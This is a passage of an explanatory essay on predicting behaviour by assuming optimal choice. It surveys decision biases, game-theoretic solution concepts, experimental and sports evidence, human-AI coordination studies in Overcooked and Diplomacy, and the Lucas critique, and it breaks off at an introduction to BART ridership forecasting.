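The overbidding matters because the counting argument works only if mistakes are scattered, and systematic errors lean in a particular direction. If 60% of people make the same mistake and 40% choose the best action, the optimality assumption predicts the wrong action for most people.

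Assuming the agent chooses the best action may still predict better than random guessing, depending on how many actions are available. If there are 35, a forecast that is right 40% of the time is far better than a random guess, which is right 2.9% of the time. If there are only two, the same forecast is worse than tossing a coin.

A favourite mistake has to be very popular to do this much damage. Suppose the agent chooses the best act with probability q, and a share s of all its errors are the same mistake. That mistake is likelier than the best act only if

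s > q/(1 − q).

An agent who is right more than half the time cannot make any single mistake more often than it chooses the best action. If the agent is right 40% of the time, its most common mistake is likelier than the best action only when that mistake makes up more than two thirds of all errors. The threshold falls to a quarter if the agent is right 20% of the time.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found one of the best-known systematic patterns in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under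 the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment as part of *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which tested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in total. The framing effect appeared again, but it was about half as large as in the original.

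Neither answer is a mistake by itself. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about that average could choose either. But someone with a fixed ranking of the outcomes has no reason to let the wording affect their choice. In the original experiment, a predictor who named the same programme under both wordings could be right at most 53% of the time, averaged over the two groups. A predictor who knew about the effect would have named the sure programme when the question was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about deaths, and would have been right 75% of the time.

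### Whether there is now a theory of mistakes

David Friedman's argument assumed that no good theory of mistakes existed. After reading Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Friedman wrote: "Perhaps one now does."

Kahneman argues that people make most judgements with a fast, automatic process and check only some of them with slow, deliberate thought. The fast process uses simple rules, and someone who knows the rules can sometimes predict the errors. One of his examples describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who was concerned about discrimination as a student. In a simple version of the problem from the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They seem to have answered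 the easier question of which description sounded more like Linda.

Friedman uses the theory to explain why people buy both insurance, which reduces their risk, and lottery tickets, which increase it. According to Kahneman, the fast process sorts chances roughly into impossible, possible and certain. Both purchases feel as if they change the odds more than they do, because insuring against a 1% chance of a fire seems to move a disaster from possible to impossible, and buying a ticket seems to move a fortune from impossible to possible.

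Friedman also offers explanations that keep the assumption of rationality. Thinking takes effort, so it may be sensible to leave most decisions to the fast process. Similarly, it isn't worth spending $100 to find out which of two cars is better if the difference is worth less than $200, because a random choice would be right half the time. Buying a lottery ticket may also be rational, because the buyer gets to daydream about winning until the draw.

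These explanations can lead to different forecasts. If people buy lottery tickets for the daydream, they should pay less for a draw held a minute after they buy than for one at the end of the week. If they buy because the chance of winning has gone from impossible to possible, the delay shouldn't matter much.

The evidence for particular mistakes is uneven. Kahneman's book relied partly on studies of priming, in which small cues supposedly changed people's behaviour without their noticing. Other researchers mostly could not reproduce the results, and Kahneman admitted in 2017 that the evidence was much weaker than he had believed. Friedman still finds the overall argument convincing but thinks Kahneman was too confident about what the patterns are and why they occur.

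A pattern of mistakes may also be real but too short-lived to be useful. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, examined whether inflation forecasters revise their forecasts too much or too little in response to news. They tested three versions of the theory that forecasters use information perfectly (the rational expectations hypothesis, or REH) and five behavioural theories, four of which assume that people overreact to news in a regular way. All eight were inconsistent with the data, because the relation between a forecaster's revisions and later errors was unstable. Someone who knew how a forecaster erred in one period could not safely assume the same kind of error in the next.

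### The boy at the lemonade stand

The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a similar problem for Dennett's method in a 1981 paper, *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted as Stich 2011). He describes buying a drink from a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little in change. On Dennett's account, the customer would first reconsider what the boy knows or wants. But Stich supposes that the boy is not very good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat.

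An ideally rational agent would also believe everything that follows logically from its other beliefs. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer who failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. The data in front of Oscar implied an equation that every competent engineer knows signals danger. But nobody could have seen this, because the theorem connecting the data to the equation was not proved until six months later. A predictor who took perfect rationality literally would have expected Oscar to stop the operation.

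Dennett accepted that we can't predict lapses by assuming rationality. Stich quotes a footnote in which Dennett says that we do predict them in practice, for example when we say that a chess player will forget about a knight after the queen moves. Dennett regarded such forecasts as loose generalisations about human weakness. If someone supported them rigorously, they would become predictions from the design stance, which are based on how the player's mind works instead of on what would be best. In a later passage he agreed that everyone relies on this kind of experience, but insisted that it is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework", meaning that the predictor starts with the rational act and then corrects it.

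Stich thinks we instead start by asking what we would do in the other person's place. This would explain why familiar mistakes don't puzzle us. His second example is Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the rule and does nothing. We can easily imagine making an arithmetic mistake but not this one, so in Otto's case we look for a hidden motive.

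Children's subtraction errors suggest that Stich and Dennett are each partly right. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many wrong answers come from children who carefully follow a faulty procedure. One common fault is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A child who does this will get 55 for 92 − 47 instead of 45, but will correctly get 43 for 68 − 25. Once a teacher has spotted the fault, she can predict both when the child will be wrong and what the wrong answer will be. As Stich says, she could not have predicted this by assuming that the child subtracts correctly. But the fault is a small change to the correct procedure, and knowing that procedure helped her find it, which is closer to Dennett's view.

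Stich also rejects the idea that natural selection would have removed most false beliefs. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may do well to avoid every berry that looks similar, although most of them are harmless. If eating a poisonous berry is 100 times as bad as missing a good one, the animal should refuse any berry with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being poisonous, even if nearly all the berries it refuses are harmless. A predictor who works out the best policy for an animal that can't tell the berries apart will forecast its behaviour much better than one who expects it to believe the truth.

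### How limited ability can make behaviour predictable

The child with the faulty procedure is easier to predict than one who guesses. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), Ronald Heiner takes this idea much further, arguing that economists have the relation between optimising and predictability backwards. A perfect optimiser would be very hard to predict because it would respond to every change in its circumstances. Real agents often can't tell which situation they are in, or which act suits it, so they protect themselves from mistakes by following simple rules, which make their behaviour regular.

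Heiner's reliability condition says when an agent should allow itself to use an extra act. The expected gain from using the act when it is right has to exceed the expected loss from using it when it is wrong. In symbols,

π·r·g > (1 − π)·w·l.

Here π is the chance that the situation suits the act, r and w are the chances that the agent will use the act when it is right and when it is wrong, and g and l are the resulting gain and loss.

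Suppose a commuter knows a shortcut that saves her 10 minutes when the main road is jammed, which happens on 10% of evenings, but adds 15 minutes when the road is clear. She recognises 80% of jams, and wrongly suspects a jam on 20% of clear evenings. Using the shortcut whenever she suspects a jam would save her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes per evening and add an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.7 minutes, so she should never use it, even though it would help on one evening in ten. This fits Heiner's claim that agents ignore actions that are useful only in rare conditions, which he uses to explain why businesses respond slowly to unusual shocks.

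Now suppose she learns to judge the traffic correctly 95% of the time. The gain rises to 0.95 minutes and the loss falls to about 0.68, so the short cut is worth using, and she will take it on 14% of evenings. A predictor who can't see the traffic and always forecasts the main road was right every time before she improved and is now right 86% of the time.

As the driver gets better at choosing the faster road, she becomes harder to predict for someone who knows less about the traffic than she does, but easier for someone who knows more. A predictor who has live traffic data and expects her to take whichever road is faster will be right 90% of the time while she ignores the jams, and 95% of the time after she improves.

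Heiner's argument is also more compatible with the optimality assumption than it first appears. Staying on the main road is the best policy for a driver who misreads the traffic that often. A predictor who knew the driver's error rates could therefore have worked out her rule by assuming that she optimises, as long as the predictor didn't also assume that she can recognise every jam.

### When other people's choices cancel an error or spread it

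Random mistakes partly offset one another in a large group. If people err in the same direction, adding more of them doesn't cancel their errors, and the outcome depends on how everyone else responds.

In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman modeled a mix of sophisticated agents, who forecast correctly, and naive agents, who don't. They found that sophisticated agents have a disproportionate influence on the outcome when people gain by doing the opposite of what others do, and that naive agents do when people gain by doing the same as others.

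Traffic is the simplest case of the first kind. Suppose 200 drivers choose between two bridges, and each bridge takes longer the more cars use it. If the bridges are identical, 100 drivers should use each. Suppose 60 drivers always take the north bridge out of habit. If the other 140 respond sensibly, 40 of them will take the north bridge and 100 the south, so the traffic is the same as if everyone had optimised. The habit doesn't change how many cars use each bridge until more than 100 drivers have it.

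Prices can work the other way. Suppose costs fall, so that every firm would charge $10 instead of $20 if all of them adjusted. A fifth of the firms fail to notice and keep charging $20. The others know exactly what is happening, and each sets its best price,

(1 − b) × $10 + b × (average price).

The number b describes how a firm's best price depends on what other firms charge. When other firms raise their prices, its best price rises if b is positive and falls if b is negative.

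| Best response to other firms | Price charged by firms that optimise | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite (b = −0.9) | $8.95 | $11.16 |
| Ignore them (b = 0) | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Follow them (b = 0.9) | $16.43 | $17.14 |

Assuming that every firm optimises gives a forecast price of $10. But when firms gain by following each other, a mistake by a fifth of them keeps the average price more than 70% of the way from $10 to its old level. The forecast is then wrong about every firm, including the 80% that do optimise.

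Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this kind of effect in *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001). Participants played firms in groups of four and repeatedly set prices. Halfway through, the experimenters announced that they were cutting the money supply to a third of its original level, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Some participants saw their payoffs in real terms. Others saw them in money terms and had to adjust for the price level themselves, so they could easily mistake a larger number for a larger real payoff. Some also played against computers whose responses they knew, so any delay in adjusting their prices could come only from their own confusion.

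Seeing payoffs in money caused only small errors when participants played against the computers, but it kept prices well above the new equilibrium for many rounds when they played in groups of people. Expecting the others to keep their prices high was enough to make participants do the same, even if they weren't confused themselves.

In both kinds of group, firms gained by following each other. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008) compared markets where firms gained by following the others with markets where they gained by doing the opposite. After a cut in the money supply that everyone knew was coming, prices adjusted extremely quickly when firms gained by doing the opposite. When firms gained by following, prices adjusted very slowly and participants lost a relatively large amount of money. The difference came mainly from what participants expected the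 others to charge. Those who gained by doing the opposite anticipated the new equilibrium, while those who gained by following mostly expected prices to stay near their old level.

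## Predicting agents who are predicting each other

In Fehr and Tyran's price-setting experiments, a firm's best price depended on what the other firms were about to charge. The optimality assumption rules out fewer acts in such cases, because an act can be best given one expectation about other people and bad given another. A predictor who knows what an agent wants, but not what she expects others to do, may find that almost every available act could be optimal. Game theorists call such situations games, and can narrow the possibilities in several ways by assuming more about the players.

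### Acts that are never best

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob gets more from Left than from Right whatever Ann does, so Left strictly dominates Right. A predictor who assumes only that Bob is rational can therefore rule out Right without knowing what he expects Ann to do.

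Ann has no dominated act. Bottom is her best choice if she expects Right, and her worst if she expects Left or Centre. The predictor can rule out Bottom only by assuming that Ann is rational and believes Bob is too. She then expects him to play Left or Centre, and Top is better than Bottom against both.

Removing Right leaves six of the nine outcomes, and removing Bottom leaves four. The elimination stops there, because each remaining act is best against something the other player might still do. In larger games it can continue for many rounds, and each round requires another layer of belief, such as Bob believing that Ann believes that he is rational. If these layers go on forever, the players have common belief in rationality. The encyclopedia describes a result, sometimes called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, that rational players with this common belief choose only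 acts that survive the elimination. Conversely, such players could reach any of the surviving outcomes.

### From rationalizable acts to Nash equilibrium

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked how much a predictor can infer from the players' rationality and information alone. Both answered with the idea of a rationalizable act, which is a best response to some belief about the other players, who must themselves be choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on without end. In two-player games, the rationalizable acts are the ones that survive the elimination of dominated acts.

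Bernheim's example, without a fourth act for each player that neither could justify, looks like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Middle and Centre, but Ann can also justify choosing Top if she expects Bob to choose Right. Bob would choose Right if he expected Bottom, Ann would choose Bottom if she expected Left, and Bob would choose Left if he expected Top, which is where the reasoning started. This cycle can repeat forever without anyone in it making a mistake, so all nine outcomes are consistent with common belief in rationality. Bernheim adds that if the players stuck to the four corners and were equally good at guessing, each would earn 3.5 on average, compared with 3 in equilibrium.

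To predict Middle and Centre, the predictor also has to assume that each player has correct beliefs about what the other will do. If both players in a two-player game are rational and each correctly predicts the other's act, their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. Neither has to believe that the other is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common knowledge of rationality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium, although many people think game theory assumes it.

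It is often unclear how players who choose at the same moment could have correct beliefs about each other. They might have agreed beforehand, share a custom, or have a lot of experience with the game. A predictor who forecasts a Nash equilibrium relies on some such source of correct beliefs, as well as on the players' rationality.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

Even when agents have correct beliefs about each other, an observer may not be able to predict what they will do. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet for lunch but can't contact each other. Each gets 2 if they both go to the good café, 1 if they both go to the mediocre one, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, because neither would gain by switching to the other café alone.

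Ann should go to the good café unless she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Bob will be at the mediocre one. If she is sure he will be at the mediocre café, and he is sure she will be at the good one, they will go to different cafés and eat alone, even though each chose the best act given their beliefs.

The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random, going to the good café a third of the time and to the mediocre one two thirds of the time. These probabilities make the other player indifferent between the cafés, and the two meet on average five days out of nine. Because any of the four outcomes can occur in this equilibrium, a predictor who forecasts only "some Nash equilibrium" rules out none of them and would score zero on Selten's measure.

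Most people would nevertheless expect Ann and Bob to meet at the good café, because it stands out. Bernheim recalls an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. New Yorkers tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two people from the same group usually find each other. If a New Yorker has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is obvious. Bernheim describes such questions as matters of psychology, not rationality.

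### What repetition and unknown payoffs allow

Repeating a game can greatly increase the number of equilibria. Suppose two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, refusing to cooperate is better for each player whatever the other does, so the predictor doesn't need to know what either player believes the other will do.

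If the game continues indefinitely, each player can cooperate until the other refuses, and never again after that. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while refusing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is a best response if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least one half. But refusing in every round is still an equilibrium too. So is an arrangement in which one player may refuse every third time without punishment, if both are patient enough.

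Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. A well-known version appears in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin 2008, a reprint of a 1986 paper). In an infinitely repeated game with sufficiently patient players, any possible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. With more than two players, the range of possible payoffs must also meet a technical condition. In the example, a player can always secure 1 by refusing to cooperate. Measured by area on a graph, two thirds of the possible pairs of average payoffs give both players more than 1, and any of these pairs can arise in equilibrium.

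The predictor may also be unsure about the players' payoffs. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for games in which the players have private information and assign probabilities to what the others know. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, concluded that "almost anything" the players do could be an equilibrium of this kind. He proved that if the players give every possibility some chance, any combination of undominated strategies is a Bayesian equilibrium for suitably adjusted utility functions. The adjustment keeps each player's ranking of the outcomes and changes only the sizes of the utility differences between them.

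For example, suppose Ann can take a guaranteed $40 or rely on Bob, which pays her $100 if he helps and nothing if he doesn't. She thinks he will help 10% of the time, so relying on him is worth only $10 on average. But if her utilities for $0, $40 and $100 are 0, 40 and 1,000, relying on Bob has an expected utility of 100 and is her best choice. A predictor who knows only that she prefers more money to less can't rule out that she will rely on him.

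Specifying the players' payoffs helps, but it doesn't settle what they believe. *Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) shows that in games where everyone chooses once, the outcomes that can occur in some Bayesian equilibrium are exactly the rationalizable ones, given the same restrictions on beliefs. Assuming equilibrium therefore rules out no further outcomes unless the predictor also specifies more precisely what the players expect.

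### Two models of imperfect players

Behavioural game theorists try to provide such a theory of expectations by studying how people play. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) describe two main approaches in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*.

The level-k model limits how far players reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Players above level 0 optimise, but their beliefs about the others can be wrong. For example, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be level 1.

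In a quantal response equilibrium, players sometimes make mistakes but have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each act, mistakes included. Each player chooses by the logit formula from the last section. Researchers can also add logit noise to the choices of level-k players.

The models can produce very different forecasts. Suppose a player chooses between rows A and B in this game, where her own payoff again comes first:

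| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 5 | 10, 30 |
| B | 20, 10 | 20, 25 |

The other player always does better with D, so the Nash equilibrium is B and D. But a level-1 player treats C and D as equally likely, so A is worth 25 points on average and B is worth 20. The forecasts below use a precision of 0.2 per point.

| Model | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% |
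| Level 1 with noise | 73% |
| Level 2 with noise | 13% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 14% |

Attitudes to risk also affect the forecast. B gives 20 points for certain, so a level-1 player who strongly dislikes risk might choose it without thinking about the other player's payoffs.

### What people do the first time they play

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) compared these models in an unusually large experiment. They generated 2,416 games like the one above, with two acts for each player and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Every game had at least one equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. They recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished. Each played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next. This produced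 93,460 choices.

The researchers measured each model's completeness on a scale from random guessing at 0% to a neural network trained on the same kind of data at 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model of level-1 players with noise and risk aversion scored 82%.

The 22% depends on how the forecasts were scored. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each row, and Nash equilibrium usually predicts that everyone will choose the same one. If 70% of people do, that forecast is off by 30 percentage points, while a forecast of 50% is off by only 20. So Nash equilibrium could pick the more popular row in every game and still have a larger error than a forecast of 50%. The preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), which has the same title and puts Nash equilibrium at 24%, shows that Nash equilibrium's average squared error was nearly twice that of random guessing.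 By squared error, its completeness would be about −94%. The researchers based the 24% on R² instead, which gave Nash equilibrium credit for forecasts that tended to rise and fall with people's choices.

The preprint also helps separate two reasons equilibrium might fail: people don't always choose their best response, and their beliefs don't match what others do.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
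| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noise | 77.5% |
| Level 2 with noise | 76.5% |

Allowing for noise while keeping beliefs consistent raises the score from 24% to 76.5%. Replacing the consistent beliefs with level-1 beliefs then adds only one percentage point. Most of the failure of Nash equilibrium in these games therefore came from assuming that people never make mistakes. The comparison doesn't include level-k players without noise, so it can't show how much changing the beliefs alone would have helped.

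People's beliefs could still be wrong. The models improved again, to about 86%, when the researchers added risk aversion and let players misjudge how noisy their opponents were. In one version that allowed both kinds of noise to vary between games, people's own choices had an average precision of 9.28, but they acted as if their opponents' precision was 1.09. By this estimate, people thought others were much more erratic than they were themselves, which can't have been true for everyone, since each player was also somebody's opponent. The results fit the assumption that people respond sensibly, though noisily, to their beliefs much better than the assumption that those beliefs match how others behave.

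Completeness rose to 97% when a neural network set the level of reasoning and both kinds of noise separately for each game. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoffs, and less consistently when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. The researchers used such features to build an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer on games that scored higher on the index and were less sure of their answers, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). A predictor can therefore estimate from the payoffs alone where the optimality assumption is likely to be less reliable.

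The participants had little reason to think hard. A point was worth one cent, and only one of the 20 games counted towards the bonus, so a 10-point mistake reduced the bonus by half a cent on average.

A model that predicts the shares well may also describe few individuals. *The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking* (Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite, 2019) checked whether each person's choices across a series of games fitted a single type of player. Even when people could lose up to 10% of the payoff and still count as fitting, equilibrium fitted nobody and level-k fitted 2.5% of people. A cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, fitted 17.5%. The most general model, which allowed any beliefs about the lower levels, fitted only 35%, though random choices would have fitted it just 0.18% of the time.

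### Players with practice

The economist David Levine describes a Nash equilibrium in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* as a situation in which nobody has anything left to learn. He therefore expects to find it among experienced players rather than in first attempts at a game.

In an experiment by Levine and Thomas Palfrey, students belonged to two unequal parties and chose whether to vote. Voting cost each student a random amount of up to 18.5 cents, and each member of the winning party received 37 cents. A vote was worth casting only if it had a good enough chance of changing the result, which depended on how many others voted. The students couldn't have calculated the equilibrium, which required a computer, but each took part in 50 elections. In electorates of 3 to 51 people, close results and wins by the smaller party occurred at rates very close to the equilibrium forecasts.

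Levine also describes an auction in which nine buyers bid in steps of five cents for an object worth $10 to each. If the highest bid is below $9.90, another buyer does better by bidding five cents more than by matching it and hoping to win the draw that breaks the tie. If everyone bids $9.90, a buyer still gains by bidding $9.95. The price should therefore be $9.95 or $10, and by the seventh auction it always was.

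Levine's example from outside the laboratory is less convincing. He says that rush-hour traffic is in equilibrium because commuters can't find quicker routes, and recalls taking a detour through the side streets of Beverly Hills and ending up behind the same truck. Most of the Minneapolis drivers could have taken a slightly quicker route, so their traffic was only near equilibrium.

Professional athletes are practiced and have much more at stake. In tennis, a server wants to serve where the receiver doesn't expect it, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If serves to the left won more often than serves to the right, the server should serve left more, so in equilibrium both directions must win equally often.

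Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 with ten professional tennis matches. They treated each server's points from each side of the court as a separate game, which gave them 40 games. Win rates for the two serve directions differed significantly in only one game, when chance alone would produce about two. But they also found that players switched direction too often to be truly random.

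A test on so few serves can miss a real difference. Suppose that, in the long run, a player would win 60% of points when serving in one direction and 70% when serving in the other. With 40 serves in each direction, the usual statistical test would detect this difference only about one time in six.

*Nash at Wimbledon*, by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders, provides a much more powerful test, using nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. The researchers needed a new statistical method because the 2001 test would have rejected equal win rates in data like these even if the rates were truly equal. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players were closer to the predictions than lower-ranked ones, which fits Levine's view that equilibrium comes with skill and experience.

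A player's next serve can be predictable even if serves in each direction win equally often. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* examined men's, women's and junior matches that passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. Serve choices could still depend on where the player had served before and how well those serves had worked, and simple rules predicted a significant number of top players better than equilibrium did. A receiver who noticed such a pattern could use it to anticipate the next serve.

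The evidence from football is similar. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) analysed 1,417 penalty kicks. The table shows how often kickers scored, depending on whether they and the goalkeeper each chose the kicker's stronger or weaker side.

| | Keeper goes to weaker side | Keeper goes to stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

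Suppose the kicker chooses the weaker side with probability p. In equilibrium, the keeper must do equally well on either side, so

58.3p + 92.9(1 − p) = 95.0p + 69.9(1 − p),

which gives p = 38.5%. Kickers actually chose the weaker side 40.0% of the time. A similar calculation says that keepers should choose it 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time.

The theory predicted these averages very well, but it doesn't help much in predicting any single kick. A predictor who always guesses the stronger side will be right 60% of the time. If the kicker plays the equilibrium strategy independently each time, studying past kicks won't improve that rate by much.

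### When it is safe to assume a perfect opponent

The penalty kick also shows how assuming an optimal opponent can be useful even when the assumption is false. If the kicker chooses the weaker side 38.5% of the time, he scores 79.6% of the time on average, whether the keeper always goes to the weaker side, always goes to the stronger side, or mixes the two. He can therefore count on that average without knowing anything about the keeper.

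John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many acts has strategies like this. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Writing x for one player's strategy, y for the other's and u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the second player can hold the first to. Both equal v, the value of the game. A minimax strategy guarantees a player this value, whether the opponent is an expert, a beginner or someone choosing at random.

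Playing the equilibrium strategy guarantees the kicker a scoring rate of at least 79.6%, but choosing a best response to a forecast of the keeper's play does not. Against a keeper who plays the equilibrium strategy, kicking to the stronger side every time also scores 79.6%, so it is a best response. But a keeper who noticed the pattern would go to that side every time and cut the rate to 69.9%.

Playing safe also means scoring less often against a predictable keeper. If a keeper always goes to the stronger side, a kicker who predicts this could score 95% of the time by kicking to the weaker side, while a kicker who sticks to the minimax strategy still scores only 79.6% of the time. But if the prediction is wrong and the keeper also goes to the weaker side, the first kicker's scoring rate falls to 58.3%.

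### Partners who don't do what is best

In a cooperative task, assuming that the other person will act optimally can lead to a low payoff. If Ann goes to the good café because it would be best for both of them, she gets 2 if Bob reasons the same way and nothing if he goes to the other one. The most she can guarantee is an average of 2/3, by choosing the good café at random a third of the time. In a zero-sum game, if she plays optimally, an opponent's mistake can't reduce her average payoff below the value of the game, but here Bob's mistake lowers the payoff for both of them.

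Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this with AI systems in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and serving soup. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, so they became used to highly skilled partners with the same habits. Others learned by playing with a model that imitated recorded human play.

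The agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents trained with the imitation of human play generally did better with people, even though the imitation was crude. The researchers explained the difference with the argument above, that an agent can safely assume a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game but can't safely assume a perfect partner.

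In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues found that recorded human play wasn't necessary. They trained an agent with many different partners, including copies saved early in training that still played badly. In an experiment with 114 people, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with an imitation of human play. An agent can therefore learn to cope with imperfect partners without accurately predicting any particular one.

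The original failure may also have had a simpler cause. According to *OvercookedV2* (Gessler and colleagues, 2025), agents trained with copies of themselves did badly with new partners in these kitchens mainly because they had seen too few of the situations a different partner could lead to. Training them on more of those situations removed most of the disadvantage, at least when the new partners were other AI agents. If this explanation is right, Overcooked is weaker evidence than it first seemed that expecting an optimal partner is dangerous.

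The board game Diplomacy involves both rivalry and cooperation, because its seven players compete for control of Europe but need each other's support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents without human data to play a version in which players can't talk. The method produced superhuman play in a two-player version, where the minimax guarantee applies. In the seven-player game, the agent's style was incompatible with that of agents whose training had started from human games, which suggests that the two groups had settled on different equilibria.

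In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues changed the method so that their agents looked for good moves but were penalized for straying too far from what people usually do. Two of these agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

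## Predicting choices in situations not yet observed

A predictor with a long record of an agent's choices may not need the optimality assumption. If the commuter has taken the river road on 190 of the last 200 evenings, she will probably take it tonight, whatever her reasons. The record becomes much less useful when the city opens a new bridge, because it doesn't show how often she will use a route she has never driven. But suppose she takes the river road because it is the fastest way home, at 24 minutes. If the bridge route takes 18 minutes, the predictor can work out that it is now the best available act.

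A second reason to assume that agents optimise, however many wrong acts there are, is that it helps predict their choices in new situations. Options, prices and rules can change overnight, but an agent's goals often stay the same for years. A predictor who knows those goals can work out the best act under the new conditions.

### When an old pattern stops holding

The best-known argument of this kind is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas made in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using large statistical models to compare policies they had not yet tried. Lucas objected that the patterns in these models came from people's decisions, which depended partly on the policies then in force. If the policy changes, people may decide differently, and the pattern may disappear just when the government is relying on it.

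Suppose 100 households each use one box of detergent a week, whatever it costs. A shop charges $10 a box for three weeks and $8 in the fourth, and everyone knows the schedule. Half the households have room to store detergent, so they buy four boxes in the sale week and none in the other weeks. The rest buy one box every week. The shop therefore sells 50 boxes in a normal week and 250 in a sale week.

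The manager now decides to charge $8 permanently. Someone who predicts from the sales records will expect sales of 250 boxes a week. Someone who assumes that each household wants one box a week at the lowest cost will expect sales of 100, because stocking up saves no money when the price never changes. The forecast of 100 is right, because the households want the same thing as before but the best way to get it has changed.

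That forecast also depends on what the households believe. If they expect the price to return to $10 next week, those with storage space will fill it, and the shop will sell 250 boxes in the first week after all.

Lucas showed that a statistical pattern can break down when a policy changes, not that it always will or that a particular optimising model will do better. Records from another shop that had cut its price permanently would have given the right answer without any theory of shoppers. The predictor may also be wrong about the agent's objective. If people wash their clothes more often when detergent is cheap, the prediction of 100 is too low. Some agents don't adjust to new rules at all, like the random traders whose market worked well under one version of the auction and much less well under another.

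### Forecasting passengers for a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction around San Francisco. It had no passengers yet, so nobody could forecast ridership from past behaviour on the line. The economist Daniel McFadden made a forecast before it opened and describes the project in Access Magazine.

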